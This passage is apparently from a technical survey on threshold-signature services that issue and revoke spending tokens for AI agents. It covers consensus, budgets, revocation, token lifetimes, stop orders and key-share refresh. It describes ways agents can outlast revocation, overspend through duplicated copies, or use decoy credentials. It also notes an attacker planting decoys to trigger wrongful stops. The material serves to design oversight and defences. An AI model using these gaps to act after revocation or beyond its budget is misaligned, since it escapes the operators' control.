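Dwork and colleagues showed how to work around this limit by assuming partial synchrony, which means that message delays have an upper bound that is unknown or holds only eventually. DISC (2007), the conference that awarded the paper the Dijkstra Prize, credited it with showing that systems can stay safe at all times and make progress in stable periods.

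In PBFT, a badly chosen timeout can delay a token but cannot make the servers issue two conflicting ones. The servers double the timeout after each failed leader change. If a change takes three seconds and the first timeout is one second, the attempts with one-second and two-second timeouts fail, and the attempt with a four-second timeout succeeds. Castro and Liskov's protocol guarantees an answer unless message delays keep growing faster than the timeouts. An agent that receives no answer should therefore treat the result as unknown and resend the same request.

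Random choices offer another way around the limit. The certification authority in Cachin, Kursawe and Poritz (2002), *Full Design of Dependable Third Party Services*, does not depend on timing assumptions. Its servers jointly generate random numbers, which their protocols use to reduce the chance of running forever to zero. The servers put all requests in one order, then vote separately on each certificate request before using their key shares. They need the vote because each server challenges the client to prove that it holds its private key, and a dishonest client might answer only some of the servers.

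### Budgets with one spender

Much of this work is unnecessary if only one agent spends from a budget. Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues proved this for digital money in *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency* (2019). People had generally assumed that preventing double spending required putting all payments in a single order.

An object's consensus number is the largest number of participants that can reach agreement using only objects of that kind and ordinary shared memory, even if some participants crash. *The Consensus Number of Untraceable Cryptocurrencies* (2026) explains that objects with a low number cannot be used to build objects with a higher one. Guerraoui and colleagues showed that an account with one owner has consensus number 1, so it needs no agreement. An account that m owners can spend from has consensus number m.

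The proof for shared accounts shows how two agents can use a budget to agree on a value. Suppose they share an account that holds $4. Each agent first publishes the value it wants both to adopt. Agent 1 then tries to withdraw $3 and agent 2 tries to withdraw $2. The account cannot cover both, so exactly one withdrawal succeeds, leaving $1 if agent 1 won and $2 if agent 2 won. Both agents read the balance and adopt the winner's value. A system that handles shared budgets correctly can therefore also solve consensus among the spenders, so it is subject to the limit that Fischer and colleagues found.

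For accounts with one owner, Guerraoui and colleagues also give a protocol that tolerates corrupted participants. The owner numbers its payments and sends them by secure broadcast, which ensures that all honest participants receive the same payments from that owner in the same order. Each payment lists the incoming payments it relies on, so nobody checks it against a balance that omits them. Payments from different owners need no common order.

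A token issuer could adapt the idea by having the purchasing agent number its requests and each server sign at most one request with a given number. With request 8, the agent includes the token it received for request 7, so a server that missed that grant can update its record before checking the balance. An honest agent with $500 left would assign number 7 to the request for parts and number 8 to the request for paper, and every honest server would sign the first and refuse the second. If the agent instead uses number 7 for both, sending the parts request to two servers and the paper request to the other two, both requests could permanently fall short of three signatures. That would freeze the agent's budget but leave other agents unaffected.

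In a preliminary test with up to 100 participants, the protocol of Guerraoui and colleagues handled 1.5 to 6 times as many payments per second as a consensus-based system and reduced delay by up to half.

The method works only while each budget has a single spender. An operator who starts a second copy of an agent, or restores one from a backup, can make an honest agent contradict itself. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, describe an agent with a budget of 100 units that produces two modified versions of itself. If each inherits the original grant, together they can spend 200. Their remedy is a ledger that retires the old version and divides its remaining budget among the new ones in a single step. With numbered requests, the two copies could not overspend, but they might both use the same number, which would freeze the budget until an administrator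 resolved the conflict.

When several agents share a budget, only they need to agree on the order of their requests. Guerraoui and colleagues suggest that an account's owners run a small Byzantine-tolerant service to number the requests. *CryptoConcurrency* (2022) lets owners settle conflicts however they like, including by telephone, and nobody else has to trust their method. For a company, the simplest arrangement is probably to have one agent number all of its department's requests, although the other agents must then wait if it crashes.

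### Dividing the budget in advance

An operator can also give each server a slice of the budget. With $500 and four servers, each server gets $125 and numbers the grants it makes from its own slice. The other servers check these grants and add their partial signatures. Only one server spends from each slice, even if many agents share the budget, so the servers do not need to agree on an order for the grants. But no slice can cover a $200 request, even when the full $500 is available, and if a server crashes, its $125 cannot be spent.

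Zhu and Wang's budget protocol divides a budget into exclusive slices, called credits, which their owners can transfer. Each credit belongs to one branch of a group of agents. Delegation moves part of a credit to another agent instead of copying it, and neither side can use the money being transferred until the outcome is final.

Zhu and Wang show how a grant can be overspent even when its money is divided correctly. Suppose a grant covers two paid calls, one each for workers A and B. B makes its call. A sends its own call but gets no reply, so the controlling program assumes that A failed and refunds the money. B spends the refund on another call, and then A's original call goes through, so the grant has been used for three paid calls instead of two.

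In their protocol, a timeout therefore never releases money. Before a payment leaves, the branch reserves the most it could cost. The reservation stays in place until the payment gateway returns a signed receipt, or proof that it has not made the payment and never will. If neither arrives, the operator can write the money off. At every moment these categories account for the whole budget:

available + in transfer + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued.

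Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can make transfers without communication. Suppose two branches lose contact while one unit of budget remains, and it belongs to neither. If each must answer from its own records, each will approve a request for that unit, because it cannot tell whether the other has received one too. They can keep working separately only if the unit already belongs to one of them.

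The design allows for crashes, partitions, malicious agents, and lost or repeated messages, but Zhu and Wang treat the credit stores and the payment gateway as trusted. They checked every reachable state of a small model with two units of budget and two actors. None of the 16,592 states broke the rules, whereas a version that refunded money after a timeout failed within a few steps. They also ran ten scenarios on a prototype, forcibly stopping its processes nine times, and found no violation. These results are good evidence for the refund rule, but the prototype did not test transfers between stores. An operator could run a credit store on PBFT so that the store survives a corrupted machine, since Zhu and Wang allow a replicated store if its transactions are durable and take effect in one order.

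### Revocation

Revoking access is simpler than spending, because two revocations never conflict and repeating one changes nothing. If an administrator sends all four servers a signed order to revoke purchasing-agent-17 but only server 1 has stored it, the other three can still sign a token for the agent. The revocation should therefore be treated as complete only after three servers have acknowledged it.

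At least two of those three are honest and will refuse the agent's later requests. That leaves at most one other honest server and one corrupted server, too few to make a token. The servers do not need to agree on an order for this. A token that honest servers had already started signing may still appear shortly afterwards, and the agent can keep using its existing tokens until they expire or a verifier checks for revocation.

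If one administrator revokes an agent's access while another restores it, servers that receive the commands in different orders will end up with different records. A single administrator can number the commands, but several administrators need a common sequence. PBFT provides one by numbering these commands along with all other requests. If the revocation is number 50, every honest server refuses the agent's requests from 51 onwards until a later command restores access. Castro and Liskov recommend revocation for recovering from attacks by faulty clients, because all honest clients see its effects consistently.

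A client checking whether access is still valid also needs answers from enough servers. In the certification authority of Cachin and colleagues, servers delete a revoked certificate, so no signed record shows that it is gone. With four servers, one may be corrupted and an honest one may not have processed the deletion yet. Two matching answers can therefore both be out of date, so the client waits for three. COCA does not order every request, which Cachin and colleagues say may make it faster, but a query that arrives during an update sometimes returns the old certificate.

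An agent may also have passed its authority to others before the revocation. In their work on self-modifying agents, Zhu and Wang require a revocation to cover all of the agent's descendants, including those that are offline at the time. The ledger records where the revocation cut the line of descent, and a gateway checks for such cuts before every protected action. A descendant that reconnects days later with a once-valid grant therefore fails the check.

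### Flaws in published protocols

A protocol can fail to keep its records consistent even when every server runs it correctly. Burgelin and colleagues at EPFL built a system in which AI agents design consensus protocols and check them in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify. The system found four previously unreported safety flaws while writing formal descriptions of existing protocols. All four are in protocols designed to survive crashes but not corrupted servers, so none is in PBFT or HotStuff.

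Two optimisations in EPaxos Revisited can cause servers to execute conflicting commands in opposite orders. In this protocol, servers record which conflicting commands must come before each new one, and the optimisations save time by skipping some of these records. One relies on information that can still change. The other skips a settled command, which also hides the unsettled commands it depends on. In an issuer, one server might grant the parts request and refuse the paper one while another did the reverse.

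The other two are in a protocol called Bodega. An optional shortcut lets one server return a new value before the leader has made it final, so a later read from the leader can return the old value. An administrator might see an agent's access as revoked and then, a moment later, as active.

The last flaw is that Bodega's software gives a request a new identifier when retrying it after a timeout, so the servers may execute the request twice. Suppose an administrator restores an agent's access but gets no reply, and a colleague then revokes it. A late retry of the first request would restore access again. PBFT prevents this if the retry keeps the original request's timestamp, because servers record the latest request they have answered for each client.

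Three of the four flaws come from attempts to make a protocol faster, so an issuer that handles a modest number of requests should probably use the plain version of a well-studied protocol. Protocols that tolerate corrupted servers can still contain such mistakes. Burgelin and colleagues cite another AI system, AGORA, which reported 15 new logic defects after examining code for four protocols, including HotStuff and Bullshark, both designed to tolerate corrupted servers.

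Formally verifying a design has become much cheaper. Burgelin and colleagues used their system to design, test and verify a new crash-tolerant protocol in about 24 hours, and using the AI model cost an estimated $199. The proof covers safety but not liveness. It applies to a formal description of the protocol, which an expert still has to compare with the actual program.

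## When the service should refuse to issue a token

A 3-of-4 issuer must sometimes refuse a request that breaks no rule. Suppose the purchasing agent asks to spend $500 while the coordinator can reach only two of the four signing servers. The request may pass the checks on both, but those checks cannot show whether the other two servers have just stored an order to revoke the agent or helped grant the same $500 to someone else.

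The issuer is right to refuse a token when the servers that received the request cannot confirm that every condition for issuing it is met. The issuer has failed if a valid request goes unanswered while at least k honest servers are running, connected and up to date. The tie between printer parts and paper is a failure if all four servers are honest, because they had everything they needed to grant one of the two requests.

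A system fails closed if it refuses a request when it cannot complete a required check, and fails open if it grants the request anyway.

The agent needs to know whether the rules forbid the purchase or the servers could not decide, because repeating the request later is only useful in the second case. It should also try a second coordinator before giving up, in case the first is corrupted and falsely reports that it cannot reach the other servers.

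### Grounds for refusal

The simplest reason to refuse is that fewer than k servers are reachable. The signature scheme enforces this refusal regardless of the servers' software, because two key shares cannot produce a 3-of-4 signature. The other reasons depend on checks that each server has to make.

A server's records of revocations and budgets may be out of date. If no revocations have arrived for an hour, there may have been none, or the link may be down. The servers can tell which is true by exchanging short signed status messages every few seconds. A server that has not received current messages from a quorum for, say, thirty seconds stops signing until it has caught up. This check matters most with a 2-of-4 threshold, because one outdated server and one corrupted server can together issue a token.

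Each server should compare its clock with the others' and refuse to sign if the difference is more than a few seconds. Ordinary drift is slow. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) puts it at about 1.7 seconds a day for an uncorrected quartz clock, so a server that accepts requests dated within 30 seconds of its own time could run for more than two weeks without correction. A false time source is more dangerous. If an intruder sets the servers' clocks an hour ahead, they will accept a request that a hijacked agent has dated an hour ahead, and the resulting token will last seventy minutes instead of ten.

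Finally, a server has to store a lasting record that keeps it from signing conflicting tokens before it releases its partial signature. If it can't store the record, for example because its disk is full, it has to withhold the signature.

### A test of recording before answering

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a service that applies this last rule to AI agents' tool calls. For each call, the service decides whether to allow it, writes the decision to a database and only then answers. If it cannot write the record, it replies that the service is unavailable. Each record contains a hash that also covers the record before it, so anyone can detect a later change to the chain.

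Shaw tested 13 kinds of fault, including a crashed database, a frozen one, a cut network link and a full disk. Each test was run five times, and five more runs had no fault, for a total of 70. Each run lasted 75 seconds, and most faults lasted 20 seconds. The clients sent 155,946 requests and kept their own record of the answers. They received 125,112 decisions and 29,166 refusals, and the other 1,668 requests got no answer.

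A checking program then compared the clients' list with the database. It found that every returned decision had a record, every record matched a request, and no request had two records. As the disk filled up, the service kept making decisions for a few seconds until no space was left, then refused every request until Shaw freed some. A loss that happens in one crash out of a hundred would probably not have shown up in only five repetitions.

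To show that the checker could detect a loss, Shaw set the database to confirm each record before it was safely on disk. Crashes in five runs then lost seven decisions that clients had already received, with at least one lost in each run. The hash chain still passed its checks each time, because a chain that has lost only its newest records has no broken link. In a token issuer, the lost records could be the only evidence that the issuer had authorised seven purchases.

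The service also recorded decisions that did not reach the client in time. It stored 287 decisions for requests that never got an answer, and it sent 4,548 answers after its client software's two-second timeout. In a token issuer, such a record could tie up $500 for a token the agent never received, unless the agent resends its request and gets the stored reply.

Keeping safe records limits the service's speed, because each customer's records must be added to the chain one at a time. One customer could get a median of 58.5 decisions per second, with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. When Shaw added 100 milliseconds to each round trip between the service and its database, only about one decision per second got through.

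All the tests ran on one laptop, with one decision service instead of a replicated signing group, and Shaw built both the service and the checker. The tests covered crashes, delays and full storage, but not break-ins. The results support having each signing server record a token before signing it, but they don't show whether several servers would agree.

### When the network splits

Suppose a cable fails and separates servers 1 and 2 of a 3-of-4 issuer from server 3. Server 4 is corrupted and can still talk to both sides. Servers 1 and 2 can get a third partial signature from server 4 and issue tokens. Server 3 can collect only two partial signatures, its own and server 4's, so it has to refuse to issue a token. If server 4 stays silent, neither side can issue tokens. With a threshold of two, server 4 could complete a token on each side, and the agents could spend the last $500 twice.

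The table applies the overlap condition for conflicting tokens to this split and some others, assuming that the corrupted servers can reach both sides and will sign anything.

| Setting | Honest servers on each side | Corrupted servers | Who can issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-4 | 2 and 1 | 1 | The side with two |
| 2-of-4 | 2 and 1 | 1 | Both sides |
| 5-of-7 | 4 and 3 | 0 | Neither side |
| 5-of-7 | 3 and 2 | 2 | The side with three |
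| 4-of-7 | 3 and 2 | 2 | Both sides |

A 5-of-7 issuer should refuse to issue a token when only four of its servers are connected, even if all seven are honest and nobody has attacked the issuer. The four cannot detect whether two of them are corrupted and also in contact with the other three. If four signatures were enough, the group of four could sign one $500 token, and the other three could sign another with help from the two corrupted servers. Spreading the servers over four sites, with at most two at each, makes this kind of stoppage rarer, because cutting off any one site leaves at least five connected.

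No better protocol could let both sides keep spending from the same budget. This follows from the CAP theorem, a conjecture by the computer scientist Eric Brewer that Gilbert and Lynch (2002), in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved. The initials stand for three properties:

- **Consistency:** the service behaves as if a single machine handled all requests one at a time.
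- **Availability:** every request that reaches a working server eventually gets a response.
- **Partition tolerance:** the service keeps its other guarantees even if the network loses any number of messages.

According to the theorem, no service that stores a shared value can guarantee all three. In the proof, two groups of servers cannot communicate. One client changes the value in the first group, and another client later reads it in the second. The second group has received the same messages as if the change had never happened, so if it answers, it returns the old value. In a token issuer, the change could be revoking purchasing-agent-17 in one city, and the read could be checking the agent's status in another city before issuing its next token.

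Gilbert and Lynch proved that this limit holds even when servers have clocks and every message either arrives within a known time or is lost. Timers help servers recognise lost messages, so a service can restrict outdated answers to periods when the network is losing messages.

Gilbert and Lynch point out that a service can be consistent while ignoring every request, so one that gives up availability must still meet some standard. They suggest that it should answer every request as long as the network delivers all messages. A threshold issuer can also answer when some messages are lost, since it needs only k honest, up-to-date servers that can reach each other.

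The CAP theorem does not apply to services that need no coordination among servers. *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2012) gives the example of a service that returns π to 100 decimal places. A service that grants permission to read a public price list still needs coordination, even though such grants never conflict, because its servers have to check whether an administrator has revoked the agent. An isolated server may be using an old revocation list.

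Isolated servers can do some useful work without issuing tokens. In the Cassandra system of Xie and colleagues, each half of a 2–2 split can keep ordering transactions provisionally, and the servers settle on one final order after they reconnect. An issuer could similarly check and queue requests, but it could not sign them provisionally, because a supplier might ship the goods before the servers discovered any conflict.

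### What the lifetime of a token decides

Agents can keep using their existing tokens while the issuer refuses new requests. A token's lifetime therefore determines how long an agent can keep working during an outage and, unless verifiers check for revocation, how long it can continue after an administrator revokes the token.

Suppose tokens last ten minutes and the agent renews each one after five. If the issuer stops just before a renewal, the agent has five minutes left, so it gets through any outage shorter than that. If an administrator revokes the agent just after a renewal, it can act for ten more minutes, plus the time by which the verifier's clock is slow. In general, with lifetime L, renewal after time R and clock error ε,

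outage survived = L − R

longest use after revocation = L + ε.

The table assumes that agents renew their tokens halfway through and that the clocks are exact.

| Lifetime | Outage an agent always survives | Longest use after revocation | Renewals per second for 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 1 minute | 33 |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 3.3 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 0.6 |

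At 58.5 decisions per second, a service like Shaw's could renew one-minute tokens for about 1,750 agents if each agent renewed halfway through its token's life. Renewing earlier lets agents survive longer outages without delaying revocation. With ten-minute tokens, renewing after one minute instead of five lets an agent survive a nine-minute outage instead of a five-minute one, but creates five times as many requests. The outage an agent can survive is always shorter than the time it can act after revocation. A verifier that works offline cannot distinguish an agent that has lost contact with the issuer from one that the issuer has refused to give a new token.

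*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that short-lived credentials do not suit long-running agents. Credentials that last too long are also common enough to matter. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) describes tokens that stay valid for hours, which a thief could use to repeat a hotel booking. It also describes a protocol that recommends short lifetimes but does not enforce them.

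A fast agent can make many calls before a ten-minute token expires. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) simulated a revoked agent that made 100 calls per time step. It made 6,000 unauthorised calls with a credential that lasted 60 steps, but only 50 with a credential limited to 50 uses. A faster agent would have reached that limit sooner, but would not have exceeded it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) also recommends limits on use, because revocation through chains of delegated offline tokens is largely unsolved.

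The drawback is that an honest agent at that speed has to return to the issuer twice in every time step, so even a brief outage stops it. Somebody also has to count the uses, and if ten tools each keep their own count, a limit of 50 could allow 500 calls.

In Deochake's system, a parent agent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, every ten seconds. Agents below it must show a heartbeat with each call, and a verifier rejects any that is more than about 30 seconds old. When an operator shuts down the parent, the agents below it lose access within 40 seconds plus clock error. In a test with a shorter limit of 20 seconds, five agents made 48 more calls in the 11.9 seconds after the shutdown, and none after that. With one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for most of the hour.

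Lost messages then cause wrongful refusals. When a tenth of heartbeats were lost in Deochake's simulation, verifiers refused 0.15% of legitimate calls if they accepted heartbeats for 30 seconds, and 1.11% if they accepted them for ten. The method also seems weak at stopping a single agent. The parent is supposed to stop sending that agent heartbeats, but all agents under the same parent use the same ones, so the excluded agent could use a sibling's copy.

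An issuer can also send revocations directly to verifiers, but delivery does not guarantee that they take effect. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) describes a test with eight gateways in front of agents' tools and two machines that each passed revocations on to four gateways. Both machines confirmed that they had stored a revocation, but the researchers had cut one off from its gateways. Those four gateways then let through all 112 of the test's 225 calls that were assigned to them. That share depends on how the researchers divided the calls, so it does not estimate how often this happens in practice. The test does show that an operator should treat a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed that it is enforcing it. A gateway that has lost contact with its source of revocations should fail closed after a set time.

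Even a gateway that enforces the revocation may not stop work that another service has already accepted. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has queued a job and reserved goods with a supplier. Someone then revokes the agent's token and ends its process, but a remote worker can still turn the reservation into an order. In the paper's protocol, each service involved must block the old authority and account for the work it has already accepted. If evidence that a service has done either is missing, the result is "indeterminate", and a timeout never changes it to "stopped".

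### Should stopping an agent need fewer signatures?

The *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions in advance, assumes that the authority that issues revocations is always reachable. If that authority is unreachable, nobody can cancel valid tokens. A threshold issuer has a similar weakness if a stop order needs as many signatures as a token. A 3-of-4 issuer with two servers down cannot issue new tokens, but it also cannot tell verifiers to reject old ones.

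A threshold of one for stop orders would solve this but would let a single corrupted server stop every agent in the company. If a stop order needs f + 1 signatures, or two out of four, at least one honest server has to approve it. This threshold gives corrupted servers no extra power over new tokens, because any two servers can already block a 3-of-4 token by withholding their signatures. In general, blocking a token takes n − k + 1 servers, which equals f + 1 when n is 3f + 1 and k is 2f + 1. A stop order does, however, add power over tokens that agents already hold.

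Stop orders need a separate key with the lower threshold of two shares, and verifiers must not accept that key for anything else. Otherwise, two stolen shares would be enough to forge a token for a purchase. Restoring an agent's access should take three signatures because it allows the agent to act again.

The lower threshold does not protect an agent if honest servers approve a stop for a bad reason. *Optional Traps* (2026) tested decoy credentials that no agent should use, and automatically revoked the access of any agent that tried one. In one trial, three attacking agents lost access the first time they used the decoy, and the system denied their 58 later requests. In another, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key found the decoy on a debugging page, used it and lost its access. Two or three servers would probably have approved that stop too, since the agent had used the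 decoy. An attacker could try to exploit this rule by placing a decoy where an honest agent will read it.

Stopping an agent by mistake does less harm if the stop is temporary. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats "suspended" and "retired" as separate states. An issuer could let any one server suspend an agent for five minutes, but require two signatures for a longer suspension and three to retire the agent permanently. A corrupted server could suspend the same agent every five minutes, so each server should get only one unconfirmed suspension per agent per day. A corrupted server could still suspend each of a thousand agents once a day. Limiting each server's total unconfirmed suspensions would prevent that, but it would also restrict an honest server that detects an attack on many agents at once.

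### Letting some calls proceed

Refusing every call during an outage can also do harm. An agent that cannot read a public price list for an hour may hold up a whole department, while one unauthorised look at the list does almost no harm. Gilbert and Lynch point out that designers often divide a system into parts that make different choices between consistency and availability. A company could let its agents read some information without a fresh token but require one for every payment.

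Shaw's service lets operators set each role to fail closed or fail open. When a call gets no decision, the client software blocks it if the role is fail-closed. If the role is fail-open, the software records that the call had no decision before letting it run. In 17,810 calls through this software, some of them made while the database, the decision service or the cache was down, no fail-closed call ran without recorded permission. But fail-open is the default, so a payments role lacks this protection if the operator forgets to change the setting.

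The main objection to failing open is that an attacker can cause the outage. Shaw's service handles at most 64 requests at a time and rejects the rest with the same error it returns for a broken database. Someone who floods it could therefore get calls from fail-open roles to run unchecked. Verifiers that accept expired tokens during an outage have the same weakness, because an attacker can get the longer token lifetime by cutting a verifier off from the issuer.

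Classifying calls as low-risk is also error-prone, because calls that are harmless on their own can do damage in combination. A fixed limit on the possible loss is safer than a general exemption. Cash machines that lose contact with the bank, for example, allow withdrawals up to a limit such as $200. A verifier could likewise accept a few small orders without a fresh token and then fail closed. With ten verifiers, the company could lose up to ten times the limit.

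For larger or more urgent actions, an operator may want an emergency override. Suppose a fire destroys two of the four servers on the day the payroll agent has to pay wages. The remaining two cannot issue a token, even if an administrator orders them to, because they do not have enough key shares. The override therefore has to be a separate key that verifiers were set up to recognise before the fire. The company could split this key among five managers so that any three can sign, and have verifiers accept it only for named payments, up to a fixed amount and for one hour.

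But an override key is one more key for an intruder to steal, and the managers may guard it badly because they rarely use it. An attacker could also cause the emergency and then send the managers a false payment to approve in a hurry. In a partition, the managers cannot see what the other side has granted, so they might release money that an agent there is already spending. Setting aside an emergency budget in advance prevents this. Alerting people outside the group after every use, then reviewing it, would make it harder for staff to use the override as a routine shortcut.

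For many companies, the simplest override is for an employee to log in to the bank and pay the wages. The employee's login does not depend on the issuer, and the bank already has limits and checks for people.

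## Renewing key shares and replacing servers under the same public key

An intruder who breaks into one server of a 3-of-4 issuer gets one key share, which is not enough to forge a token. But the intruder can copy that share, leave unnoticed, and break into a second server a few months later and a third the following year. With three shares, the intruder can sign anything, despite never having controlled more than one server at a time.

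*How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) introduced a model of what later papers call a mobile adversary, an attacker whose faults move through the network like a virus. In this model, operators detect infections as fast as new ones appear, so the attacker holds only a limited fraction of the machines at any moment but may eventually reach every machine.

The limit f on corrupted servers must therefore hold for as long as the key shares stay the same. If each server has a 1% chance of a break-in per year, as before, the risk that an intruder collects three of the four shares grows from about 4 in a million over one year to about 450 in a million over five.

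The remedy is share refresh, in which the servers replace all their key shares while the public key stays the same. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a secret that has to last five years. With a weekly refresh, an attacker has one week instead of five years to break into enough servers. For the 3-of-4 issuer, this cuts the five-year risk to about 7 in a billion, if every break-in starts and ends within a single week. An intruder who stays on a server gets each new share, so the operator also has to remove intruders.

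### Adding shares of zero

Shamir's method stores the key as the constant term of a polynomial, so the servers can change all the other coefficients without changing the key. In the protocol of Herzberg and colleagues, each server chooses a random polynomial whose constant term is zero, evaluates it at every server's number, and sends each of the other servers the value for its number. Each server then adds the values it receives, and the one it computed for itself, to its key share and erases the old share.

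In the toy example modulo 17, the key is 11 and any three of five servers can sign. Suppose the servers' refresh polynomials add up to 3x + 4x².

| Server | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 2 | 16 | 2 | 11 | 9 |
| Change | 7 | 5 | 11 | 8 | 13 |
| New share | 9 | 4 | 13 | 2 | 5 |

Servers 1, 2 and 3 still have the weights 3, −3 and 1. Their new shares give 27 − 12 + 13 = 28, which is 11 modulo 17, so the key has not changed.

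An intruder who copied the old shares of servers 1 and 2 and now steals the new share of server 3 gets 6 − 48 + 13 = −29, which is 5 modulo 17. The intruder cannot correct this result, because server 3's share could have changed by any number from 0 to 16. The change is unpredictable as long as at least one server chooses its polynomial at random and keeps it secret.

The public key is still g^11 after the refresh, so verifiers check old and new tokens in the same way and do not need to know about it. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) uses the same method for a newer signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers.

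A corrupted server could change the shared key to 12 by dealing a polynomial with a constant term of 1, and verifiers would then reject every new token. To prevent this, each server publishes commitments to its coefficients for x and x², but none for a constant term. If one server had dealt the whole polynomial 3x + 4x², its commitments would be C₁ = g^3 and C₂ = g^4. Server 2, which received 5, would check that g^5 = C₁² × C₂⁴. The exponents on the right add up to 6 + 16 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17. If the constant term were not zero, the two sides would differ.

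A server that finds a mismatch publicly accuses the dealer. The dealer must then reveal the value and prove that it matches the encrypted message it sent. Everyone can see which of the two is lying, so the honest servers all exclude the same bad polynomials.

An intruder may also have copied the key that a server uses to decrypt its messages, and could use it to read the messages sent in every later refresh. The servers therefore replace these communication keys too, and each signs its new key with the old one. An intruder who has the old key can announce a false replacement, but the real server will announce its own. The two conflicting signed messages prove a break-in, and the operator restarts the server.

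Herzberg and colleagues assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of the servers in any period. A server corrupted during a refresh counts towards the limit in both the old and new periods, because the attacker sees both of its shares.

### Restoring a lost share

A mobile attacker can also destroy shares one at a time. In a 3-of-4 issuer, destroying two shares makes the key unrecoverable. To detect losses early, the servers compare their records of the public keys for all the shares. A server whose record for its own share differs from the majority's needs a new copy of that share.

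The other servers disguise their shares before sending them to the damaged server, which could otherwise compute the whole key. They do this by adding the values of random polynomials that equal zero at the damaged server's number. Suppose server 3 has lost its new share, 13, and the polynomials add up to x² − 2x − 3, which is zero at x = 3. Servers 1, 2 and 4 then send 5, 1 and 7 instead of 9, 4 and 2. The weights for finding the value at 3 are −6, 1 and 6, so server 3 computes −30 + 1 + 42 = 13. If it tries to compute the key from the same numbers, it gets 8 instead of 11.

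### Recovery in COCA

COCA, the certification authority of Zhou and colleagues, refreshes its shares as part of a wider recovery procedure. Each server should also reload its program from a read-only medium, which removes anything an intruder has installed, and then repair its stored certificates. To do this, the servers exchange lists of the valid certificates they hold, and each fetches any it lacks. COCA's signature on every certificate keeps a corrupted server from inserting a false one.

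An issuer's budget records may have no such signature. A recovering server can instead copy a state that a quorum has confirmed, such as a PBFT checkpoint, and then apply the later requests in order. It should not sign anything until it has caught up.

The window of vulnerability is the time an intruder has to collect enough shares. COCA sets no limit on message delays, so it cannot define this window as a fixed period such as a day or a week. Instead, the window opens when a server starts one recovery and closes when the server finishes the next, so every recovery belongs to two windows.

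An attacker who slows the network can lengthen the window. If a recovery that normally takes seconds takes three days, an intruder who has one share gets three more days to steal another. Zhou and colleagues expect that, in practice, the uncompromised parts of the system will run at predictable speeds, so an operator can estimate the window's real length and investigate an overdue recovery as a possible attack.

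Each COCA server tries to start a recovery after a set interval on its own clock. It does not take part in a recovery if too little time has passed since the last one, which stops an attacker from keeping the servers busy with constant recoveries.

Herzberg and colleagues' protocol would not suit COCA, because it assumes a common clock and messages that reach everyone instantly. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, describes a refresh protocol that needs neither, so it tolerates some attacks that delay messages.

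With four servers, a refresh in COCA took an average of 1,990 milliseconds on a local network and 5,200 milliseconds over the Internet. On the local network, about half of that time was spent on the exponentiations used to check shares, which modern processors do much faster. Over the Internet, the measured server was idle 87% of the time, so faster processors would help little. Refreshing once a day over the Internet would take less than 0.01% of the day.

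These figures leave out the repair of stored certificates, and the prototype did not reload its program. Reinstalling a server would probably take minutes. A restarting server counts as crashed, so an issuer that must also tolerate one corrupted server during the restart needs six servers and a threshold of four.

### Passing the key to a new group

A refresh keeps the same servers and the same threshold. An operator who wants to replace a server or grow from 3-of-4 to 5-of-7 can use resharing, in which an old group passes the key to a new one without putting it together. *How to reshare a secret* (2024) describes four steps:

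1. Each old server chooses a random polynomial whose constant term is its own key share. The degree is one less than the new threshold.
2. It sends each new server the polynomial's value at that server's number.
3. The new servers agree on a set of old servers that dealt their values correctly. The set must be at least as large as the old threshold.
4. Each new server multiplies the values from that set by the old servers' Lagrange weights and adds them up. The result is its key share.

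Suppose old servers 1, 2 and 3 pass the toy key to three new servers, any two of which will be able to sign. The new threshold is two, so each polynomial is a line.

| Sender | New server 1 | New server 2 | New server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old server 1, with 9 + 2x | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| Old server 2, with 4 + 5x | 9 | 14 | 2 |
| Old server 3, with 13 + x | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| New key share | 3 | 12 | 4 |

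New server 1 computes 3 × 11 − 3 × 9 + 14 = 20, which is 3 modulo 17. As a check, the shares of new servers 1 and 2, weighted by 2 and −1, give 2 × 3 − 12 = −6, which is 11 modulo 17. The new group has the same key with a lower threshold.

Step 3 is the difficult one because, as in distributed key generation, the shares match only if all the new servers use values from the same senders. The servers therefore need a Byzantine agreement protocol or a public record that they all read the same way.

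The new servers must also check that each old server passed on its real share. drand's *Concepts*, the specification of a network whose servers jointly publish random numbers, describes this check. Each new server compares the commitment to the constant term of an old server's polynomial with the public key of that server's old share, and rejects the old server if the two differ.

An ordinary refresh cannot lower the threshold, but the documentation of a widely available FROST library did not make this clear. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-58359* (2025), signing with the lower threshold failed after such an attempt, which could also weaken the participants' shares. The toy example suggests why. A refresh for a threshold of two would add a polynomial of the form bx, which leaves the 3x² in the original polynomial unchanged, so signing still takes three shares. An intruder who sees one server's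 share before and after the refresh can also work out b and update every share stolen earlier.

### Agreeing which group is current

Anyone who can choose the new group of servers can gain control of the key. A corrupted coordinator could list three of an intruder's machines as new members, and honest servers would then send those machines everything they need to sign. The old servers should therefore accept a new group only when several administrators have approved it.

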